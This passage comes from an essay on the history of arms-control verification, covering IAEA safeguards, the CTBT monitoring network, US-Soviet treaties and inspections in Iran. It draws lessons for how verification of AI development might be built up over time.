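Habits and rules are hard to separate because each shaped the other. But North Korea had signed the same kind of agreement as Iraq, and in 1992 inspectors allowed for the possibility that its declaration was incomplete. Their legal rights had hardly changed since 1990, so much of the narrowness of earlier inspections must have come from habit, or from doubt that the Board would support bolder ones. The Board had since urged the IAEA to use its powers in full.

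Some of the IAEA's old habits helped when it began to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors already knew how to sample carefully and compare measurements with a state's account, and these skills exposed North Korea. Gruemm's rule of treating every state as a possible cheat also suited the new task. The harm came from the belief that inspectors should not look beyond the declared material.

Such a belief could return. While governments were debating the protocol, IAEA officials assured them that they did not expect to ask for access to equipment makers' factories. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that such assurances set a high bar for using a right and could allow lax inspection to recur. The Board set a similar bar on paper in 1992 when it remarked that special inspections should be rare, and a right that officials hesitate to use does little to deter cheating.

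### What the existing agency was worth

Mayhew classes the reforms of 1991 to 1997 as reactive. He notes that delegates to a 1990 conference reviewing the NPT drafted recommendations for strengthening safeguards before anyone knew about Iraq's undeclared nuclear activity, and he thinks some measures might have come without that discovery. But the conference did not adopt the drafts, and the model agreement had not changed in two decades. Within about seven months of the Security Council's resolution on Iraq, the IAEA put its first reform proposal to the Board. It seems very likely that without Iraq there would have been no protocol in the 1990s.

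The failure came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors under the Security Council's authority. Its defeat also left it unable to influence the debate in Vienna. Routine safeguards would not have revealed the weapons programme, since the IAEA found nothing wrong in any of its checks. Supporters of weak checks on AI who expect failures to drive improvement therefore need to explain how anyone would notice the failures.

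Experience seems to have mattered more after the shock. Between 1998 and 2002 the IAEA worked out how to combine the old and new measures, including where it could relax some routine checks. Mayhew considers this partly the IAEA's own initiative. The Board accepted the plan with little discussion, which he attributes to momentum from the protocol and the promise of savings. The IAEA improved its methods without a new scandal, though governments had only recently paid close attention to the subject.

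Governments could probably have managed quite well in Iraq without the IAEA. The Security Council had created a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with Iraq's other prohibited weapons, and UNSCOM had not grown out of a weaker predecessor. According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM and the IAEA worked closely together and by the summer of 1991 had found chemical, missile and nuclear programmes clearly larger than Iraq had admitted. Without the IAEA, the Council could have given UNSCOM the nuclear work as well, with experts on loan from governments. But Iraq had just lost a war and was in no position to refuse.

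North Korea would have been a harder case without a safeguards agreement, because there would have been no official declaration to disprove and inspectors would have had no right to take swipes inside the plant. The United States would still have had its satellite images, but other governments would have had to choose between an American accusation and a North Korean denial. The IAEA gave them a finding from inspectors who worked for all of them, and a Board that could vote on it. South Africa falls somewhere between the two. Its government was so eager to be believed that it might have invited another team, but it would have had to find one its critics trusted.

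Committee 24 could finish the protocol in under a year because the rules agreed in 1971 already required states to declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors, and because IAEA staff had spent five years preparing a draft. Without the agency, governments would have had to negotiate those basic duties first, while the shock of Iraq was fading. They might still have succeeded, as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did. A reasonable guess is that having the agency already in place saved governments several years and made them more likely to finish before they lost interest.

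## The nuclear test monitoring network built before its treaty took effect

The IAEA began by inspecting under binding agreements and improved its methods over time. By contrast, scientists who wanted to verify a ban on nuclear tests spent almost twenty years designing and rehearsing a worldwide monitoring system before governments agreed on a treaty. Governments then built most of this system, the International Monitoring System (IMS) of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), although the treaty has never entered into force. The IMS is the main historical example for the instruments-first view.

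### Scientists from both sides of the Cold War

In September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep its radioactive products in the rock. After that, a government trying to detect a rival's tests might have only shock waves in the ground to rely on. Experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out whether that would be enough. According to Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, which would identify 90 percent of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. The posts were never built. Inspectors would have had to investigate the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

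According to Console, an Italian seismologist who attended many of the later talks, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left an expert meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify which existing and planned stations should belong to a worldwide seismic monitoring system, how they would exchange data, and what the data-processing centres would need. It had no authority to negotiate a treaty.

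Experts from 27 countries came to one or more of the first four sessions. The countries included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, India, Pakistan, and neutral countries such as Sweden and Finland. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined soon afterwards, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman, also a Swede, succeeded him.

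*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification*, a 2017 paper from the London verification organisation VERTIC, describes the Group of Scientific Experts as starting when there was little or no political interest in a test ban. The group's research did not depend on the state of any negotiation, so it could continue for two decades while relations between the superpowers worsened and improved. Its link to the disarmament conference also helped, because the official mandate made governments willing to send experts and pay for stations and tests.

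Governments also gave up little by joining, since the experts mostly exchanged earthquake recordings and no country had to admit foreign inspectors. This fits the build-up view's first premise, that states grant modest access more readily than deep access.

### Three rehearsals

The group had to begin with the technology of the 1970s. Analysts at each station measured the arrival time and strength of seismic waves by eye and sent the figures by telex, over the network that weather services used, at 80 bits per second. At that speed, a line working around the clock would carry less than a megabyte a day. The group therefore divided the data into two levels. Stations would routinely send Level I data, a short list of measurements for every signal. They would send Level II data, the full recording, only on request, for events that looked interesting.

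It then ran three worldwide trials, known as GSETT-1, -2 and -3, in which participants recorded and analysed mainly natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Date | What participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 1984 | Level I measurements, mostly over the weather network | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Level I measurements and full recordings, about 3.1 megabytes a day | The same four cities |
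| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | Recordings in real time, from seismic stations at first and later from other kinds | One prototype centre in Arlington |

The first trial showed that countries on both sides of the Cold War could pool routine measurements over existing lines. The second added full recordings sent over faster links. The third tested whether a single centre could run the whole monitoring operation continuously. More than 50 nations ran stations, supplied data or sent staff. The centre eventually took in data from over 200 facilities and listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins, about 53 a day.

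Much of this work carried over directly. The software from Arlington went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002, and many of the scientists who had trained on the prototype went on to support the permanent system. The permanent system also used some older instruments. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe a group of seismometers in southeastern Norway that the United States had paid for in the late 1960s, chiefly to record Soviet tests. In 2000 it became the first facility the new organisation certified.

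Governments negotiated the CTBT between 1994 and 1996. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators "drew heavily" on the group's results and on the experts in its delegations. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, so he may overrate its influence, but the transfer of software, staff and stations supports the claim. By 1994 the group had been at work for about eighteen years, so technical work alone had not produced a treaty, but it gave the negotiators a tested design once governments were ready.

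### An organisation that prepares for a treaty

States that had signed the CTBT set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna on 19 November 1996. Its legal position is odd because it builds and runs a verification system for rules that do not yet bind anyone. Giovannini (2021), in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*, explains that the usual justification is Article IV of the treaty, which requires the system to be able to meet the treaty's verification requirements on the day it enters into force, so the system has to be built beforehand.

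In 1996 many people expected the treaty to take effect soon. Then India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Construction of the network slowed but continued. According to Giovannini, it continued because many governments, including the American one, found that the network gave them data their own national systems could not match, and because the treaty's supporters hoped a working network would persuade the remaining states to ratify.

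The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples, 337 facilities in total. The stations consist of 170 for seismic waves, 60 for infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), 11 for sound in the sea and 80 for radioactive particles and gases. Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of* (2025) counts 307 facilities collecting data, about 91 percent of the plan. Progress has been slow. The Commission had certified 274 facilities by February 2013 and 303 by November 2021.

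The Commission had an approved budget of $129 million for 2023 and employed 301 people from 90 countries, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023). Its budgets since 1997 total the equivalent of $2.9 billion, about 18 percent of which went to installing and upgrading stations. The signatories fund the Commission, and the European Union, Japan and the United States have also given money, software or equipment. Host countries are responsible for running the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which support the main ones.

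The network cost far more than its planners expected. Giovannini, citing sources in the organisation, writes that it had cost nearly $1 billion to build and run, against an early estimate of about $80 million. The Commission's own figures imply that it has spent about $2.3 billion on all its verification programmes, presumably a wider category.

### How the network finds an explosion

*A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) describes most of the process. Stations timestamp each measurement using GPS, and about 90 percent of stations send their data to Vienna within 30 seconds. Software there looks for signals that stand out from the background noise. Many stations have a group of sensors spread over several kilometres, so the software can estimate a wave's direction and speed from the order in which it reached them.

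The software then works out which signals came from the same event. An event at time *t*₀ reaches station *i* at

*tᵢ* = *t*₀ + *T*(*Dᵢ*, *h*),

where *Dᵢ* is the distance to the station, *h* is the depth of the event and *T* is the travel time, which seismologists know from earlier earthquakes. There are four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and *t*₀. Arrival times at four stations are therefore enough in principle, and each further station reduces the error. An error in the assumed travel time moves the answer, since a wave near a station may cover about 8 kilometres in a second. From 1999, Ringdal organised five years of work by specialists from about twenty countries to correct the travel times for the network's stations.

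Depth is a good way to rule out an explosion. Some of the energy from an underground event reflects off the surface and reaches a distant station shortly after the direct wave. For a nearly vertical path, the delay is about 2*h*/*v*, where *h* is the depth of the event and *v* is the speed of the wave in the rock above. At 6 kilometres per second, the delay is 10 seconds for an earthquake 30 kilometres down and about a third of a second for a bomb 1 kilometre down. Nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres deep, so an event with a clear ten-second delay is natural.

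For shallow events, analysts compare the types of seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compression waves and relatively weak waves along the Earth's surface. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source in some directions and towards it in others, and the surface waves are usually stronger than those from an explosion of the same size. The comparison is harder for smaller events because their surface waves are too weak to detect above the background noise. In October 2024 the network recorded two small events in northern Iran, and research on these differences helped confirm that they were natural.

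Analysts in Vienna check the computer's results and send signatories a daily bulletin, which typically lists more than 100 events. Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but a quarry blast is an explosion too. The best evidence that a test was nuclear is xenon, a gas that fission produces and that can leak out through rock. Different forms of xenon decay at different speeds, so their proportions also show when the fission took place. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days and xenon-131m one of 11.8 days. After *t* days, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 has grown by a factor of

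2^(*t*/5.25 − *t*/11.8),

which is about 39 after 50 days. (Analysts also have to allow for xenon that forms later, as other fission products decay.) Weather data then let them trace the air backwards to places the gas might have come from. Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, and analysts have to rule these out.

The Commission's staff do not accuse any country of violating the treaty. Ringdal and colleagues point out that the treaty leaves member states to judge suspected violations, whereas the IAEA's secretariat draws its own conclusions. A government therefore needs its own experts, or a friendly country's, to use the data.

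### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times since 2006, and the network detected every test. Auer and Prior give details for the first three.

| | 9 October 2006 | 25 May 2009 | 12 February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Seismic stations that detected it | 22 | 59 | 94 |
| Radioactive traces | Xenon-133 in Canada, and xenon at a mobile station in South Korea | None | Xenon in Japan and Russia, seven to eight weeks later |

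Each whole step in magnitude means a tenfold increase in ground motion, so the motion in 2013 was about six times as large as in 2006. The network had also grown, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the new stations and how much from the stronger signal. In 2013 signatories received the first data on the explosion's location and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The area within which the network could locate a test shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100 over the six tests, the last in 2017.

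Xenon was less reliable evidence than seismic signals. The network detected no xenon after North Korea's 2009 test, and it took almost two months to detect any after the 2013 test. When no gas escapes, the seismic record is the main evidence, and governments that doubt it would want an on-site inspection.

These results are strong evidence that the network can detect explosions of the size North Korea carried out, whatever the government says about them. They are weaker evidence about concealment, since North Korea announced its tests and seismologists knew where to look after the first one. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Robert Floyd, who heads the Commission, claims that the network detected every *declared* North Korean test, including the smallest (Floyd 2026). This claim would be hard to extend to undeclared tests, because nobody can count the ones the network missed.

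### Explosions too small to judge

Floyd puts the network's detection level at 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size, so a state could break it with a test below that level. A state might also hide a larger test by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a big underground chamber so that less of the shock passes into the rock. As an illustration, if a chamber weakened the shock fiftyfold, a 5-kiloton test would look like a 100-ton one.

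In February 2026 a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, alleged that China had done this at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at an IMS station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, which he thought fitted neither an earthquake nor mining. Floyd replied that the station had recorded two events twelve seconds apart, both far below 500 tons, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from those data alone. China denied the test and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own.

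Both sides had the same measurement from the network, but it did not settle the argument. Yeaw may have seen other evidence, but he has not made a case that outsiders can check. The dispute followed a more general one in late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had ordered the Pentagon to test "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first.

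Better instruments might narrow the gap. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large conventional explosive underground, officially to improve detection of small nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connects the experiment with the allegation against China. But because the United States ran the experiment itself, other governments may be slow to trust the method as proof of a Chinese violation. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided this problem by developing its methods jointly.

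### No inspectors until the treaty is in force

The CTBT provides for on-site inspections to settle doubts like these, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force. Inspectors could look for argon-37, a gas that the IMS stations cannot measure well enough, but they would have to arrive within months because its half-life is 35 days. By the time Yeaw presented his evidence, about 59 half-lives had passed, and no argon-37 from June 2020 could have been left to detect.

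Even with the treaty in force, inspectors might arrive too late. In *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, a paper for the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2013) note that a council of 51 states would have to approve each inspection. A suspected state could lobby the council's members to delay while the radioactive gases decayed.

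The Commission practises inspections anyway. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes its third full-scale exercise, in which about 250 experts take part, with one team playing the inspectors and another the inspected state. The first two were in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and the Commission had planned to hold the third in Sri Lanka in 2025. At this rate, most inspectors will take part in only one or two full exercises in a career, which is much less practice than IAEA inspectors got from routine visits.

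The supply of data from the stations is also less assured than it would be under a binding treaty. Giovannini explains that states send the data voluntarily, so a government could stop at an awkward moment without breaching a treaty in force. In 2022 the auxiliary seismic stations, which host countries look after, delivered about 83 percent of the data they should have, while the main seismic stations delivered about 92 percent.

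Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States, which has never ratified. A few weeks later it finished the last of the 32 IMS facilities on its territory. Russia still runs its stations and sends their data to Vienna, and Russian experts joined the exercise in Namibia, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Chernenko's interview with Floyd for the newspaper Kommersant. Voluntary technical cooperation has continued for at least three years despite Russia's political decision against the treaty.

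### Upkeep and a fixed design

Governments find it easier to pay for new stations than for repairs to old ones. Giovannini describes how the publicity around construction faded, leaving the Commission to ask for maintenance money for a treaty that was unlikely to take effect. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (August 2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring work. The Commission now plans maintenance over a rolling twenty years to spread the cost. In Norway, which strongly supports the treaty, the institute responsible for the national stations had its government funding cut for many years before it recovered to about the 1999 level in real terms.

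The network is also used for purposes other than treaty monitoring. Tsunami warning centres in 21 countries receive its data, and in 2011 its stations tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in Japan. These uses probably help the network survive, because they give governments a reason to keep paying for it even if they expect nothing from the treaty.

Giovannini writes that nobody can change the set of monitoring technologies until the treaty enters into force. Negotiators left out satellite images in the 1990s because they were too expensive, but commercial images are now cheap and plentiful. This gives some support to the entrenchment view, because the early system locked in the choices its members made at the time. But the Commission has kept improving the equipment within the agreed technologies, for example with more sensitive xenon detectors. The restriction exists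 because governments cannot amend a treaty that is not in force, and a less rigid text could have avoided it.

### Why the network's early start worked

The Group of Scientific Experts and the Commission grew as the build-up view predicts. Modest exchanges of measurements led to exchanges of full recordings and then to a permanent centre. Many of the same people were involved throughout, and no scandal forced these steps.

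The scientists were measuring the right thing from the beginning. The early system was weak because it had few stations and slow communications, and both could be improved. Checks on AI procedures are indirect, so wider coverage would not fix their weakness.

Seismologists could also find out how good their system was before anyone cheated. Earthquakes happened every day, and governments had already carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, many of them recorded, so seismologists could check how often a method misclassified one as the other. That let them estimate *q*, defined earlier for AI as the chance that a forbidden event passes unnoticed, at least for explosions above a certain size. AI researchers have no comparable supply of models known to be dangerous. The test-ban case is therefore direct evidence for starting work on instruments early. It supports early procedural checks only if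 those checks give researchers something to calibrate their tests against, as the fifth premise of the build-up argument requires.

The dispute over Lop Nor shows that direct measurement also has a lower limit. For explosions below about 500 tons, governments are again arguing about ambiguous signs, and their conclusions depend a good deal on whom they already suspect.

### Does early building remove a reason to ratify?

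When the United States was considering the CTBT in the 1990s, supporters argued that there would be no monitoring network without ratification. Spring and Dodge point out that this proved false. By 2013 the Commission had built or was building 314 facilities, and the United States benefited from them without having ratified. The paper is right about the network but careless about the treaty itself, wrongly listing Syria among the states that must ratify it and leaving out China and the United States.

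A government deciding whether to ratify might weigh the value *D* of the network's data and the value *I* of what only a treaty in force can provide, such as inspections, against the burden *C* of binding itself. If it could get the data only through the treaty, it would ratify when *D* + *I* exceeds *C*, but if it gets the data anyway, it will ratify only when *I* alone exceeds *C*. Building the network early therefore removes the decisive reason to ratify for any government whose *C* lies between *I* and *D* + *I*.

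It is hard to say whether any such government exists. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, before the Commission had certified its first station. The prototype centre in Virginia was already running by then, so senators may have assumed that the data would keep coming. The United States also had its own means of detecting tests. The threat of losing the network seems unlikely to have changed many votes.

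Building the network early could also make ratification more attractive. A government may refuse to ratify because it doubts that anyone can detect cheating, and a working network reduces that doubt. Lassina Zerbo, Floyd's predecessor, said in 2016 that nothing would persuade states to ratify better than a sustainable monitoring system. The record since then is discouraging. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and in 2014 eight were missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the same eight and adds Russia, although ratifications by other countries have brought the total to 179.

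So neither effect is visible among the states that matter most. They seem to have refused to ratify for reasons the network does not affect, such as wanting to keep the option of testing or waiting for a rival to ratify first. Each has little to gain by ratifying alone, because inspections could not begin until the other eight did too.

The Commission could have tried to withhold the data from states that did not ratify. That would have preserved *D* as an incentive, but the network depends on stations in those states. Russia alone hosts almost a tenth of the planned facilities, and it might have had less reason to keep them running after 2023 if withdrawing its ratification had also ended its access to the data.

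## Political conditions as a rival explanation

The governments that have held out against the test-ban treaty seem to have reasons that a monitoring network can't change. On the politics-first view, earlier checks make just as little difference to nuclear verification in general. One could test this by comparing agreements that had a weaker predecessor with agreements that had none, or by looking at what happens to strong checks when political relations get worse.

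### From satellites to inspectors

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze missile launchers, under SALT I, and to limit missile defences. Neither country admitted inspectors under these agreements, and each relied on its own intelligence, mainly satellites, which diplomats call "national technical means". SALT II, signed in 1979, relied on the same methods.

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Mayhew and colleagues describe inspections at the missile bases, support sites and elimination facilities named under the treaty. Each side could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

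The INF Treaty's strong checks did follow SALT's weak ones, but nobody practised inspecting during the SALT years. Some things carried over, such as the use of satellites and a joint commission for compliance disputes. The INF Treaty needed inspectors mostly because it covered different weapons. Satellites can count silos, but the main Soviet missile covered by the treaty travelled on a mobile launcher.

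The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 is a more plausible predecessor. Its 35 signatories, including both superpowers, agreed to let each other inspect military exercises in Europe, and each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. The Soviet Union thus accepted compulsory inspection on its own territory 15 months before it signed the INF Treaty.

The Stockholm agreement counts as a precedent, but there was little time to learn from it. American inspectors first used it in the Soviet Union in August 1987, after Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on principles for the INF Treaty at Reykjavik in October 1986. The Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty probably both came from the same change of policy under Gorbachev. The Soviet government had also offered three inspections a year for a test ban in early 1963, so its willingness to admit foreign inspectors had not grown steadily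 since then.

### START I and the treaties after it

START I, signed in 1991, is stronger evidence that verification builds on earlier checks. It limited long-range missiles and bombers, and its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. Its methods resembled those both countries had already used for three years under the INF Treaty. The two governments exchanged regular data on every missile, followed each one from production to destruction, and sent inspectors at short notice to check a sample of the declared sites.

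Verification then weakened. In 1993 the two countries signed START II, which included inspections, but it never took effect. The next treaty, SORT (2002), had no verification provisions and depended on those of START I. START I expired in December 2009, and for the next 14 months American and Russian inspectors had no treaty to work under.

New START restored inspections in a simpler form in 2011. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's missile sites, with interruptions, for more than thirty years, but that experience was not enough to keep the inspections going once the two governments had fallen out.

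### A treaty that waited sixteen years for its measurements

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. To enforce that limit, each government had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic recordings. Seismologists use a relation of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend partly on the rock. If the rock at one site adds an amount *d* to the magnitude and the analyst doesn't know it, the estimated yield is too large by a factor of 10^(*d*/*b*). With *b* at 0.75 and *d* at 0.3, the factor is about 2.5. A lawful test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of 250.

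Rock at the main Soviet test site transmits seismic waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. Exchanging data on the rock and on past tests would have helped, but the treaty's original protocol provided for this only on ratification. The United States delayed ratification, at first because President Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban and later because President Reagan's officials considered the treaty impossible to verify.

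In a joint verification experiment in 1988, each country measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculated the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October.

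This case partly supports each view. A weak treaty created a dispute over a measurement, and scientists settled much of it once they had access to explosions of known size. That is close to the fifth premise of the build-up argument, that early access helps people learn what to measure. But the access came fourteen years after the signing, when Soviet policy changed. The 1974 treaty had made the calibration data conditional on ratification, and the lack of that data helped to delay ratification. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring developers to share calibration data before the main obligations take effect.

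### Methods without an agreement

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a project to place surplus weapons material under international inspection. The two governments could not let inspectors take ordinary measurements, because the results might reveal how they built their bombs. Engineers therefore designed an information barrier, in which a detector examines a closed container, a computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only whether the contents pass.

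The initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement in operation. Mayhew and colleagues mainly blame a loss of political momentum, which makes it a good example for the politics-first view. But technical questions also remained. The experts had worked out approaches only for plutonium, and they had not settled how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Better political conditions might have produced an agreement, but they would also have given the engineers more time.

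A related American–Russian programme fared better. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, while American monitors checked documents and took measurements at the plants. Russia earned money from every shipment, so it had a reason to keep letting the monitors in.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts ten agreements and projects by whether weaker checks on the same subject came first and whether strong verification followed. Verification counts as strong if outsiders gained wide access to the places that mattered, at least for a time.

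| Agreement or project | Weaker checks first? | Strong verification? |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the missile defence treaty, 1972 | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No |
| SALT II, 1979 | Yes | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, as revised in 1990 | Yes | Yes |
| START I, 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No | Yes |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, 1997 | Yes | Yes |
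| Trilateral Initiative, ended 2002 | Yes | No |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Yes | Yes |

Strong verification followed in five of the seven cases with a weaker predecessor and in one of the three without. This seems to support the build-up view, but there are very few cases. If predecessors made no difference and the six successes were distributed among the ten cases at random, the group of seven would include five or more of them a third of the time.

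An agreement's date is a better guide to whether it gained strong verification. All five agreements from 1987 to 1997 did, compared with only one of the other five. A split that clean would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But this figure overstates the support for the politics-first view, because the period was chosen after the results were known. Four of the five agreements also depended on the new policy in Moscow, so those four are closer to a single observation than to independent ones.

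Several cases are hard to classify. SORT and New START came after a stronger treaty, the CTBT has a strong monitoring network but no inspections in force, and the 1971 safeguards model widened coverage while reducing access to large plants. Another author could classify some of the ten cases differently and get a different result.

### A score for 31 agreements

A larger comparison comes from Uppsala University, where Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements for the intensity of their verification. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

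- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how deep inspectors' access goes;
- whether independent inspectors or the parties themselves do the checking;
- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them;
- provisions on national technical means;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than agreements on less dangerous ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, the Antarctic Treaty 17.35 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed 13.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory with cameras, scored 36.47, above the average for agreements on more dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues think the political conditions of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the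 weapons does.

The four highest scores went to START I (58.69), New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 Iran deal (48.82). Wan and colleagues attribute these scores to "political symmetry". In their treaties, Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand rigorous checks and similar means of insisting on them. Symmetry can't be sufficient, however, since the same two countries signed the SALT agreements and accepted no inspectors. It also doesn't explain the Iran deal's high score, since that deal was hardly symmetrical.

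The score is rough. Wan and colleagues produced it at a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose the weights themselves. They weighted the number of mechanisms and the depth of access most heavily, at 2.0 each, and what they call institutional architecture less. This probably lowers the scores of agreements that rely on a standing international inspectorate, and so may contribute to their finding that agreements among many states have weaker verification. Readers can change the weights in an online version.

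The score also measures provisions, not what inspectors did. New START keeps its 56.84 although nobody inspected anything under it for its last six years. The score has no variable for politics, so the political explanation is an interpretation of the exceptions that has not been tested against the data.

Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be feasible for the most advanced AI models, but think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain. They add that a strong political push could change this.

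### Who accepted the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is a different kind of test because each government decided for itself whether to accept it. The NPT Briefing Book counts 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025, about three quarters of the 190 for which the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024. Reaching that number took 28 years.

If experience of inspection made governments more willing to accept further inspection, states with a long history of it should have adopted the Additional Protocol early. Many did, including the industrial states of Western Europe and Japan. But Argentina and Brazil, where inspectors have visited reactors for decades, have been among the main holdouts, along with Egypt. Brazil has argued that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside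 the NPT. Both objections concern the conduct of other states, so more routine inspections would not answer them.

Some states joined as part of a bargain. The United Arab Emirates accepted a protocol when it negotiated nuclear cooperation with the United States in 2009, before it had any power reactors. Many others had almost nothing to inspect, so joining required little of them. The count of 144 therefore overstates how much resistance the IAEA has overcome. In the terms Downs and colleagues use, the protocol is shallow for a country with no nuclear industry and deep for one with enrichment plants.

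### Access in Iran since 1974

Differences between countries can't explain why inspectors' access changed within Iran. Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. Instead it twice applied the protocol provisionally, which meant it could stop whenever it liked.

| Period | What inspectors could see | What had changed politically |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–2003 | Declared material and plants | Iran had joined the NPT |
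| 2003–2006 | Wider access under the protocol | Exposure of secret nuclear work, then talks with Britain, France and Germany |
| 2006–2016 | Declared material and plants | The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 2016–2021 | Wider access again, with extra monitoring | Sanctions relief under the 2015 deal |
| 2021–June 2025 | Declared material and plants, with less monitoring | The United States had left the deal and restored sanctions |
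| Since June 2025 | Some undamaged plants | Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites |

Inspectors' access in Iran widened twice and narrowed three times, each time after a political event, so gains in access do not appear to have been permanent. Inspectors had about 29 years' experience there before the first widening, which happened because secret nuclear work was exposed.

Experience still helped when politics allowed. The negotiators in 2015 did not have to invent rules for wider inspections, because the Additional Protocol already existed and Iran had applied it before. Inspectors also knew Iran's declared plants. After Iran stopped applying the protocol, the agency kept measuring enriched uranium at declared sites, which is why it can say how much Iran had in June 2025.

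On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. The finding concerned Iran's failure to account for uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, described the suspension of inspections as "complete" (IAEA, 2025).

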